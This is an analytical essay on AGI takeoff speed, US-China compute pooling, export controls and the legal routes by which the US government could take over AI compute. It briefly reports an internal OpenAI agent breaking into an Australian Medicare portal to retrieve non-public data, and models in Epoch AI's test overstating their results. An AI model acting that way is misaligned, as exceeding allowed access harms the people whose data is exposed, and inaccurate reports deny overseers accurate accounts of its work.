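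One objection is that no project can innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo replies that it doesn't need to, because each project can use its own private discoveries as well as everyone's public ones. Suppose the world publishes 100 discoveries a month, while the leading project makes 12 and its nearest rival makes 10, and both keep theirs secret. The leader makes only a small fraction of all discoveries, but after a year it has 24 more to work with than its rival. If having more discoveries also speeds up research, the gap grows even faster.

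Leaks are the main threat to this strategy. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading, but there are fewer people to watch in a single project than in a whole economy. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to test a bomb. Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up research much more than it speeds up spying.

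One step in the essay overstates the leader's advantage. Kokotajlo imagines a one-year lead that narrows to six months, and he equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, six months correspond to only 5 to 50 years. The lead would reach the 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times as fast.

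After criticism, particularly from Christiano, Kokotajlo made a more basic correction to the argument. A clock-time lead is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current position. Suppose the follower is 12 discoveries behind and can draw on shared progress of one discovery a month. The leader is then 12 months ahead. If shared progress speeds up to ten discoveries a month, the lead shrinks to about five weeks. But if each side hoards its ideas and accelerates only through its own work, the follower goes through the same stages a year later. The lead stays at 12 months, and the gap in capability keeps growing. Christiano conceded that a major nation might gain a decisive advantage even in a gradual takeoff.

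So a slow takeoff could help either side. If ideas spread freely, a lagging state is behind by less clock time, and pooled compute helps it use those ideas. If the leader keeps its ideas secret, the lagging state has to do the research itself with fewer chips. Even free exchange doesn't necessarily remove the leader's advantage, since a follower five weeks behind in the example still lacks the same 12 discoveries.

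Complete secrecy is unlikely in the next few years. The AI Futures Project expects both countries to tighten security considerably, but thinks severe measures would slow research. If a government isolated researchers on a military base and banned their phones, many would quit.

### If the leader pools as well

A takeoff slow enough for China to pool its compute is probably slow enough for the US to do the same. Once both have finished, the ratio of compute between their projects depends mainly on how much each country has, and the lagging state's gain from pooling first has largely disappeared. If a lagging state can pool in six months while the leader takes 18, it has a year in which the leader's compute is still divided, but after that it needs more chips or better ideas.

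But American centralization might cause the Chinese centralization it is meant to counter. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, points out that the American lead could then stay the same, or even shrink if China centralized more efficiently. China might also try harder to steal the project's weights, or blockade Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. More bureaucracy and less competition could also slow the American project. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that centralizing would not make the US much more likely to reach AGI first.

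On the 2024 shares, the effect of American pooling depends on what China would have done otherwise. If China was going to pool anyway, American pooling raises the leader's advantage from at most twice the compute to five times. If China would have stayed split, and American pooling provokes it to pool, the advantage falls from 15–20 times to five, and the US would have been better off leaving its companies alone. The 15–20 figure is based on DeepSeek, with 1% of world compute. For a Chinese company with 3%, the advantage falls only from between five and seven times to five. Provoking China therefore reduces the advantage most if China's compute is currently very scattered.

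In a fast takeoff, a leader that had pooled its compute beforehand might reach superintelligence before its rival could respond. In a takeoff lasting several years, the rival has time to copy the policy and to make a blockade effective. Losing new Taiwanese chips for three months would hardly change the outcome of a takeoff run on existing hardware, but losing them for three years could deprive the US of most of the compute it was counting on.

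Hadshar and Davidson admit that their view would be wrong if China lacked the chips to compete, or if the US turned out to be unexpectedly good at centralizing. Their doubts about the leader's efficiency also apply to the laggard. A Chinese national project would have its own bureaucracy and would lose the benefits of competition between Chinese companies.

### Export controls and the laggard's chips

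Pooling raises the compute of a country's largest project once. After that, the project can grow only as fast as the country obtains chips, and American export controls have restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In a fast takeoff, the chips already installed would matter most, so new restrictions would come too late to have much effect. In a slow takeoff, restrictions could affect several years of chip deliveries.

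The controls limit supply and raise costs. In 2025, the AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that they made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. These companies were spending only about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies. China's largest chip manufacturer, SMIC, lacks the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of advanced chips by the early 2030s if the US enforced its controls poorly, but only in the late 2030s if it enforced them well and extended them to key equipment.

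Many chips currently get past the export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Selling these chips isn't illegal in China, so the government would face no obvious legal barrier to acquiring them for a national project. Finding them all could be difficult, though. Reporters have described dozens of distributors, some filling orders of only 200 or 300 chips.

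Legal sales could add about as much compute to a Chinese pool as all the smuggling so far. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculated that a US rule capping exports at half of American sales could let about 890,000 advanced chips into China. The H200 is about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic, so this would increase the stock in China by almost half. Two-thirds of the new total would be 1.8 million H100-equivalents, slightly more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

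China's chip production is growing more slowly than the world's stock of AI compute, which has recently been tripling each year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively forecast that SMIC's advanced capacity would grow by about a third each year, from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. China could make AI chips faster by giving them more of those wafers, and Huawei is building its own factories. But one of Huawei's recent systems needs about twice the wafer area of Nvidia's to provide the same compute, so China would need far more capacity to match American output in compute than to match it in number of chips.

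The AI Futures Project thinks enforcement could decide whether a slow takeoff helps China. It expected a slight American lead in 2027 to fall almost to zero by 2030 if controls were weak, and a large lead lasting until 2035 or beyond if they were strong. The forecast for weak controls is hard to reconcile with a Chinese share of only 15% in 2031, unless China pools much more successfully than the US or makes up the difference with better algorithms.

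### A slowdown by agreement

The leader might also lengthen the takeoff deliberately, to make AI safer. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that if the US did this while still trying to beat China, it could delay by only a few months. A longer delay would use up its lead. The US government could also sabotage Chinese projects to gain time, but that would risk escalating the conflict.

*AI 2040* recommends a verified agreement between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence until 2040. Several companies in several countries would keep developing AI, publish their research methods and reach similar levels of capability, which is the reverse of the consolidation in *AI 2027*'s alternative ending. China has a good reason to accept because, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* puts it, China is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement.

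The help a slow takeoff would give lagging states is also the main political objection to it. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that access to American algorithms and time to catch up are the concessions Washington would be least likely to make. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would be equally hard for Beijing to accept.

Kokotajlo now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, slowing the US would slow China too. This argument is plausible as long as Chinese developers mainly copy American ones, but the policy would be much riskier if China had pooled enough compute to make the next discoveries itself.

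## How long a takeoff might last

Forecasts of takeoff length range from a few months to more than ten years, partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they use different milestones for the start and end of takeoff.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The AI Futures Project uses four main milestones. The first is the Automated Coder. The second is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which judges what to research as well as the best human and makes a company's human researchers obsolete. The third is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The fourth is superintelligence.

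In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an AXRP podcast interview, the group's forecaster Eli Lifland gave a median of two years from Automated Coder to superintelligence. His median from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI was about 15 months, so the choice of endpoint changes the estimate by about nine months.

Subtracting one forecast date from another can be even more misleading. Lifland's median dates for those first two events were 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but he thought getting from the first to the second would probably take 15 months. The takeoff has a small chance of starting very late and a small chance of lasting very long. When a forecaster adds the start date and the length together, these small chances push the median date of the second event to more than the median length after the median start date.

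In the *AI 2027* scenario, the takeoff from full coding automation to superintelligence lasts about a year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. If progress continued at that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75%, at which the takeoff would last about 16 months.

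Other forecasts count from the present. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites a simple model by Forethought's Tom Davidson. The model's November 2026 estimate was about a year until superintelligence, if AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software alone.

| Start | End | Estimate | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Lifland's median | 15 |
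| Automated Coder | Superintelligence | Lifland's median | 24 |
| Full coding automation | Superintelligence | *AI 2027* | 12 |
| Full coding automation | Superintelligence | *AI 2027* at 65% speed | 18 |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | Davidson's simple model | 12 |

### How the AI Futures Model works

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Project's model simulates the leading AI company many times, with different values for the uncertain inputs. It has three stages.

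The first stage predicts when AI will automate coding. It uses the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. An AI's time horizon is the length of the programming tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. The forecasters guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would have and extend the trend to that point. They then adjust for slower growth in chips and staff, which would delay the milestone, and for AI's help with AI research, which would bring it forward. They also think each doubling of the time horizon may come more easily than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon.

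The second stage covers research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. An Automated Coder helps a company set up experiments faster, but the experiments still need chips. This stage is short if automated coding speeds up research a lot despite that limit, or if AI already has good taste by the time it takes over the coding. It is also shorter if taste improves quickly as models become more capable.

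In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. Extra coding ability helps less and less, so most of the acceleration has to come from better research taste. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas become harder to find. The balance between these two effects largely determines whether the takeoff lasts months or years.

The group measures that balance by looking at how long it takes AI to double the speedup it gives to research. Let b be the length of each doubling divided by the length of the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take

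d × (1 − bⁿ) / (1 − b) months

Suppose superintelligence requires ten doublings, the first takes three months, and each one after that takes b times as long as the one before. If b is 0.7, the ten doublings take just under 10 months. If b is 1, they take 30 months, and if b is 1.2, they take about 78. A modest increase in b can therefore lengthen a takeoff from less than a year to more than six years.

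The group's older model, which it used for *AI 2027*, had a b of about 0.7. In the newer model's median case, b is 1.2 if only taste improves. It is below 1 in 38% of the simulations and below 0.7 in 17%. The slow cases are faster than the formula implies because the company also keeps adding compute.

Three quantities go into b: how much more a top researcher learns from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves, and how quickly ideas become harder to find. The second accounts for most of the change since *AI 2027*. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly AI had passed through the human range in other skills. Lifland told AXRP that essentially nobody had studied it directly, at least in public.

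### From the model's output to a forecast

The table shows the chance that AI gets from Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and within three, first as the model calculated it with Lifland's inputs and then after his adjustments.

| Length of takeoff | Model output | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 12 months | 26% | 30% |
| Under 36 months | 43% | 60% |

Lifland makes a larger adjustment for factors the model leaves out. AI could also design better chips, speed up their production and automate much of the wider economy. These changes take longer than software improvements, but Lifland thinks they could matter within a year or so. That makes a takeoff that stalls for lack of compute more likely to still finish within three years. Companies with vast amounts of AI labor could also switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Unknown errors in the model probably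 make its takeoff too fast, but Lifland thinks the factors it leaves out outweigh those errors.

Lifland told AXRP that his 80th percentile for the length of a takeoff was about ten years, perhaps a little more. Together with the estimates in the table, this gives roughly a 30% chance of a takeoff under one year, 30% for one to three years, 20% for three to ten years and 20% for longer.

Kokotajlo trusts the model's estimates of takeoff length less than its estimates of arrival dates. In December 2025 he expected little evidence about takeoff speeds to emerge over the next year, and thought disagreements about how to model a takeoff mattered more than the exact inputs.

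### What changed in 2026

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) was almost entirely about when the takeoff would start. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. They made these changes mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo made only minor changes to his takeoff inputs, which slightly shortened the takeoffs he forecast.

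In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) made their takeoff forecast somewhat longer and moved their arrival dates only slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better methods. Their earlier version had ignored this delay, which matters most in the fastest takeoffs.

Brendan Halstead, who published his first forecast in that update, made further adjustments by hand. He gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum takeoff length, to allow for unknown steps that must happen in sequence. He also capped the takeoff at two, five or ten years in three-quarters of the simulations, to allow for automated chip production. Both adjustments apply to the period from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. They seem sensible, but the numbers are guesses.

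In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By the November update, all the forecasters thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. AI had not reached the first milestone when they wrote, so if it reached the second by then, it would have gone from Superhuman AI Researcher to expert level at nearly everything in under 14 months, though superintelligence could take longer.

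An earlier start may make a fast takeoff more likely. In the December 2025 model, b was below its *AI 2027* value in 17% of all simulations, but in 35% of those where AI surpassed human coders in 2027. This is partly because the forecasters assumed that if AI improves quickly at coding, it will probably do so at research taste too. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the connection was right. But a later takeoff could also be extremely fast, because companies would have far more chips when it started.

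### Two other models

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate how much AI could progress through better software, without additional chips, after it has fully automated AI research. They think there is about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress at recent rates would happen in less than a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would happen in one year.

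Converting this into a takeoff length requires knowing how far away superintelligence is when AI takes over the research. The chance of reaching it within 12 months is about 60% if it is three years away at the old pace, and about 20% if it is ten years away. Lifland's 30% lies between these figures, although he counts from an earlier point, when AI has automated only the coding.

The two approaches also use different evidence. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson and Houlden rely mainly on how quickly developers have reduced the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. There is a longer record of that trend than of research taste, but it comes from a period when people were doing the research. Neither approach has data from an AI that fully runs its own research.

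METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published in February 2026, uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. The main variable is f, the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. People do the remaining tasks and limit the speed of research, so research labor becomes 1/(1 − f) times as productive. If AI does half the tasks, labor is twice as productive, and if it does 99%, 100 times as productive. Greater efficiency and more compute then raise f further, but it never reaches 100%.

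The model's median date for 99% automation is 2032. It doesn't forecast how long the takeoff will last after that, because it doesn't model superhuman research taste separately. The model assumes that AI could do between a quarter and half of the work in January 2026, so going from about half to 99% would take roughly six years. A takeoff would include nearly all of that period if it starts when AI can do "most" AI research, but would leave out much of it if it starts at the Automated Coder.

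### The evidence from late 2026

The most important new evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, this had less than a 4% chance.

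The public evidence for those conclusions is limited. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an internal index of AI capabilities were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

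To double the pace of AI progress, researchers would have to become much more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that software would have to improve two to three times as fast, because growth in training compute contributes the rest of the progress. If research depends equally on labor and on compute for experiments, software progress speeds up only by the square root of the increase in labor, so labor would have to be four to nine times as productive. Since ideas also become harder to find, Cotra arrives at about ten times, close to the twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff informally report.

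If that estimate is right, the takeoff may already have begun under the looser definition. In the formula from METR's February model, a tenfold gain in labor means AI does 90% of the work, though the estimate and the model define the gain somewhat differently. The model assumed that the gain in January was between 1.33 and 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

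This evidence is stronger on when a takeoff might start than on how long it might last. It suggests that AI research is already well on the way to automation, but the length of a takeoff depends on whether each further speedup comes sooner than the last. Cotra notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That favors a shorter takeoff, although a bottleneck may only appear later. The square-root relationship suggests a longer one because, if it holds, making software progress another ten times faster would require another hundredfold increase in labor.

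The recent trend is also less explosive than the latest speedup might suggest. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a 1.2-fold speedup in May, because AI's contribution had grown more slowly than in most of the simulations they first kept.

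Epoch AI's test of research taste, reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), gave a different result. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method.

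This is compatible with METR's finding, since AI could greatly speed up coding and running experiments while people still supply the best ideas. Epoch AI's result matters for takeoff length because weak research taste at the start would lengthen the second stage of the AI Futures Model. It also suggests that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive later. But the result covers only one method, and the newest models' prior knowledge makes it hard to tell how quickly this weakness is disappearing.

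The track record of AI forecasts is almost entirely about when advances arrive. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions about things like revenue and test scores and found most of them too slow. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, missed by more than AI experts did, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Nobody has scored a forecast of takeoff length, because no takeoff has finished. Forecasters who expected advances too late may or may not also overestimate how long a takeoff would last.

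Expert opinion has moved toward faster progress, though not unanimously. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who had long argued for a slow takeoff, now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He warns that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when a milestone arrives. Better measurements would help with forecasting, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure.

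### A working range

A reasonable range for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence is six months to three years, with a middle estimate of 12 to 24 months. There is perhaps a 30–50% chance that the takeoff lasts less than a year, and roughly a one-in-four chance that it lasts more than three. These estimates assume that nobody deliberately slows the takeoff. The 9.6-month break-even point from the earlier example of a six-month consolidation falls inside the range, so pooling could help or hurt even if it went as planned.

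Most of this range rests on judgment. Companies and outside researchers can measure growth in compute and, less reliably, the recent pace of progress. They can't directly measure how quickly research taste will improve once AI runs its own research, or how far superintelligence will be from that point. Lifland's adjustments alone raised the estimated chance of a takeoff under three years by 17 percentage points. Putting the chance of a takeoff under one year above his 30% takes further judgment and depends heavily on evidence from Anthropic that the public can't see.

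## How long it takes to order a takeover and make it hold

A government has to notice the takeoff, issue an order and get companies to obey it before engineers can combine any chips. In past cases, these steps have taken from a few days to several months.

### Learning of the danger

An incident in Australia shows that a government can go months without knowing about a serious AI event. Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past test and training runs. On September 10 it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an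 address meant for tips from the public. Staff saw the email the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on September 15. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

News of the breach took 92 days to reach the top of the government. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to report it, so a government that passed the report up instantly would have saved only nine days.

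A company would probably notice a takeoff sooner than it noticed one stray agent, because its own researchers would see AI doing their work. But it would have more reason to keep quiet, since the news might prompt the government to take its chips. American officials have closer contact with the leading companies than Australian officials do, which should help them find out.

Australia is planning a regulator that could penalize companies that don't "rapidly" notify the government of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The legislation is due in 2027, at least six months after the breach. A similar American rule would help with pooling compute only if it also covered sudden progress in AI research.

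### What the Defense Production Act allows

The president's most useful existing power is to put defense orders ahead of a company's other orders, under Title I of the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon places these priority orders routinely, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. Commerce Department rules normally give a company 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject one, depending on the order's rating. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell computing time, so a large priority order for it would be a fairly ordinary use of the act.

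Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which comes closer to what pooling requires. President Trump used this power on a small scale during the pandemic, although the Conference Board says no president has invoked it since the Cold War. He signed an allocation memorandum on April 3, 2020, and four days later the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) began holding back exports of masks and gloves. An allocation order can therefore take effect within a week, but stopping shipments at a port is much simpler than giving one company's data center to its competitor.

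The president must make two findings before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The first is that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Advanced AI chips would probably qualify, and a president with a prepared draft could sign the findings in a day.

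The act doesn't clearly let the government seize a company. The 1950 version let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. The president can still tell a data center whose work to run first, which may be enough for pooling chips, but he can't use the act to take ownership of Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

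It is also doubtful whether the government could use the act to obtain model weights. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. A company could argue that the weights of an unreleased model fit both exceptions. The government could rewrite the rules, but the company could then challenge the new ones.

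There is also no good precedent for making an unwilling company develop a new product. On March 27, 2020, Trump told officials to use the act to make General Motors produce ventilators, and the government signed a contract with the company on April 8. But General Motors had already started preparing to make ventilators with a specialist manufacturer. An order to retrain a model, or to help a rival use it, would require skilled work from people who might think the order was illegal.

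A willful violation of the act carries a fine of at most $10,000, which is small for such wealthy companies, and up to a year in prison. Executives would worry more about prison, but a government in a hurry would more likely ask a judge to enforce the order than prosecute. The company could then contest the order in court.

Few officials know the act well enough to draft such an order quickly. Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* quotes a retired congressman with long defense experience who admits that "virtually no one, including me" really understands it. Seven departments and two agencies can use its powers, so they could also spend time arguing over which of them should.

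### Whether the act is still in force

Most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it, and recent renewals have been short. The act lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025), and later to September 30 (Congressional Research Service, February 2026 update).

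The act now probably expires on December 11, 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), an August draft of part of a stopgap funding bill, would move the expiry to that date. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported that the stopgap became law on September 2 and funds the government until the same day. If the final law kept the draft's clause, the act will lapse six days after December 5 unless Congress extends it.

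A lapse would stop agencies from issuing new priority-rated contracts or adding ratings to existing ones. But the law firm Haynes Boone thinks agencies could arguably still place new rated orders under framework contracts that already carry a rating. So a government that feared a lapse during a takeoff could sign rated framework contracts with cloud companies beforehand.

Two of the sections that never expire matter for pooling. One protects companies from damages when they comply with an order under the act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A cloud company could then hand Anthropic's computing time to a government project without owing Anthropic damages. The other lets competitors make voluntary agreements with the government's approval and gives them a defense against antitrust suits.

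Voluntary agreements take time even in an emergency. FEMA held a public meeting about one for medical supplies in May 2020, and it took effect in mid-August. The president must first find that conditions may threaten national defense. Trump made a finding in those words on June 11, 2026, in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about defense production, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A similar finding for AI would take little time, but the negotiations among competitors would take much longer.

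Congress might renew the act in a narrower form. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend it to September 2031 but allow Title I orders only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The president can declare a national emergency himself, so this would add only a small step and perhaps another argument for a lawsuit. A June proposal published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days. That limit would hardly matter in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one the government could lose its authority over the chips partway through.

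### Emergency law, eminent domain and new legislation

Declaring a national emergency only activates powers that Congress has put in other laws, so a president can't seize anything through the declaration alone. One of those laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, covers threats from abroad and foreign interests in property, so it would help the government block a Chinese customer's access to chips but would be a poor basis for merging American companies.

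A president could still rely on a weak legal argument for months. Trump used the 1977 law to impose broad tariffs in April 2025. A trade court ruled against them on May 28, but an appeals court kept them in force while the case continued, and the Supreme Court struck them down only in February 2026. An unlawful pooling order that also lasted ten months could outlast a fast takeoff. The government can't count on that, though, because judges might suspend the order during the appeal.

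The Selective Service Act of 1948, a draft law, gives the government a more direct power. Under one section, the president can order goods for the armed forces from a plant and take possession of the plant if its owner refuses. The goods must be for the military alone, and Congress must have authorized their purchase. Government lawyers would have to argue that a data center is a plant and that computing time is something it produces, and no court has settled either point.

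Eminent domain lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Under a 1931 law, the government owns land as soon as it files a declaration and deposits its estimate of the compensation, and the two sides can argue about the price later. But the law doesn't cover chips, and the government needs separate authority from Congress to acquire the property.

A new statute would answer most of these objections, and Congress can pass one quickly in a crisis. During the 2008 financial crisis, the Treasury sent Congress its bank rescue proposal on September 20. The House rejected a version on September 29, and President Bush signed a revised one on October 3. Without a crisis, even popular bills can stall. A House committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate.

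### Railroads in 1917 and steel mills in 1952

The American government has taken over a whole industry in a hurry before. When the United States entered the First World War in April 1917, the railroads' presidents promised to run their lines as one national system. But each railroad still wanted the most profitable traffic, and by winter loaded freight cars had jammed the eastern ports. After more than eight months of voluntary cooperation, President Wilson proclaimed a federal takeover on December 26, and it took effect at noon on December 28.

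Treasury Secretary William McAdoo, whom Wilson put in charge, immediately told the railroads to share tracks, terminals and equipment. In mid-January, with the lines still jammed, the government shut most factories east of the Mississippi for five days, partly to save coal and free the railroads. Traffic recovered only as the winter ended. McAdoo removed the railroads' presidents from operational control in May and appointed federal managers who answered to him. The first locomotive built to a common government design arrived in July. The government took control of the railroads in two days but needed about five months to start running them as a single organization.

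Wilson had two advantages. A 1916 law explicitly allowed the president to take over transportation in wartime, and he promised the owners compensation from the start. In early January he asked Congress to guarantee each railroad its average income from the previous three years, and Congress passed the guarantee on March 21, 1918. The owners argued about the details of their contracts until September, but the trains kept running under federal control. The government returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920.

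President Truman had neither advantage when he seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, during the Korean War. Steelworkers planned to strike the next day, and Truman feared that this would cause a shortage of weapons. He ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over the mills, and Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running them for the government. The companies went to court within hours. A district judge ruled against Truman on April 29, an appeals court let the government keep the mills for the time being, and the Supreme Court struck down the seizure on June 2 by six votes to three. The workers then went on strike until late July.

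Truman's control of the steel mills lasted 55 days and was mostly nominal. The same executives kept running the mills, and nobody tried to combine them. He had rejected slower legal routes, including the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property, which the government told the Court was too cumbersome for the emergency. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. In 1947, Congress had considered and rejected a general power to seize plants in labor disputes.

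A president who seized AI companies today could face a harder case than Truman did, because Congress has since let the requisition power expire. A judge could infer from that that Congress doesn't want presidents to have it. An order that only set priorities for computing time would be much closer to what the law allows, and would put the president in a position more like Wilson's than Truman's.

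Pooling compute also takes more work than the railroads' new managers had to do at first. A freight car can run on another company's tracks, but an AI model may need weeks of work before it runs well on another company's chips. The five months McAdoo took to reorganize management therefore show that the steps after a takeover order can be slow, but they are little help in estimating how fast engineers could reassign computing time.

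### Pressure on AI companies in 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. It wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic wouldn't lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him until the evening of February 27. *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes the ultimatum and Amodei's ethical objections.

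Anthropic refused. Instead of invoking the act, the government announced that it would label the company a supply chain risk, which would discourage military contractors from using its products. Anthropic sued on March 9. A federal judge in California sided with the company on March 26 and temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on April 8 an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. Six weeks after the ultimatum, the Pentagon still didn't have the terms it wanted.

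A company that objects to a takeover could plausibly get a first court decision within a month. The California ruling came 27 days after the deadline, and the first ruling against Truman's seizure came 21 days after the seizure. The California case is weaker evidence of how a court would treat a priority order for computing time than of how quickly it would rule, since Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for its views.

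The episode also divided the industry. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night the deadline expired. A government that needs only one company's model can play rivals off against each other. This tactic is less useful for pooling compute, because a government that needs every company's chips eventually has to deal with the company that refuses.

Officials and AI companies also discussed government ownership in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI reportedly proposed a 5% government stake. That stake would give taxpayers a share of the profits and might make the government better informed, but it wouldn't let officials redirect OpenAI's chips or Google's. Some lawmakers were already wary of such deals. Williams (2026), in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, reported in June that a Senate panel wanted to limit the Pentagon's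 equity investments, create an oversight board and require regular briefings. Such rules would slow down a government that tried to gain control by buying shares.

Nvidia's leadership crisis in November shows that presidential pressure can work faster than a formal order. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive on November 12. The board insisted that it wasn't considering his return, but reinstated him on November 23. *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia* (Cook, 2026) recounts a Washington Post report that Hegseth and other officials had discussed threatening the board with the Defense Production Act. One unnamed official said the government could make Nvidia shift production to less profitable military work. The Pentagon said these discussions "never happened".

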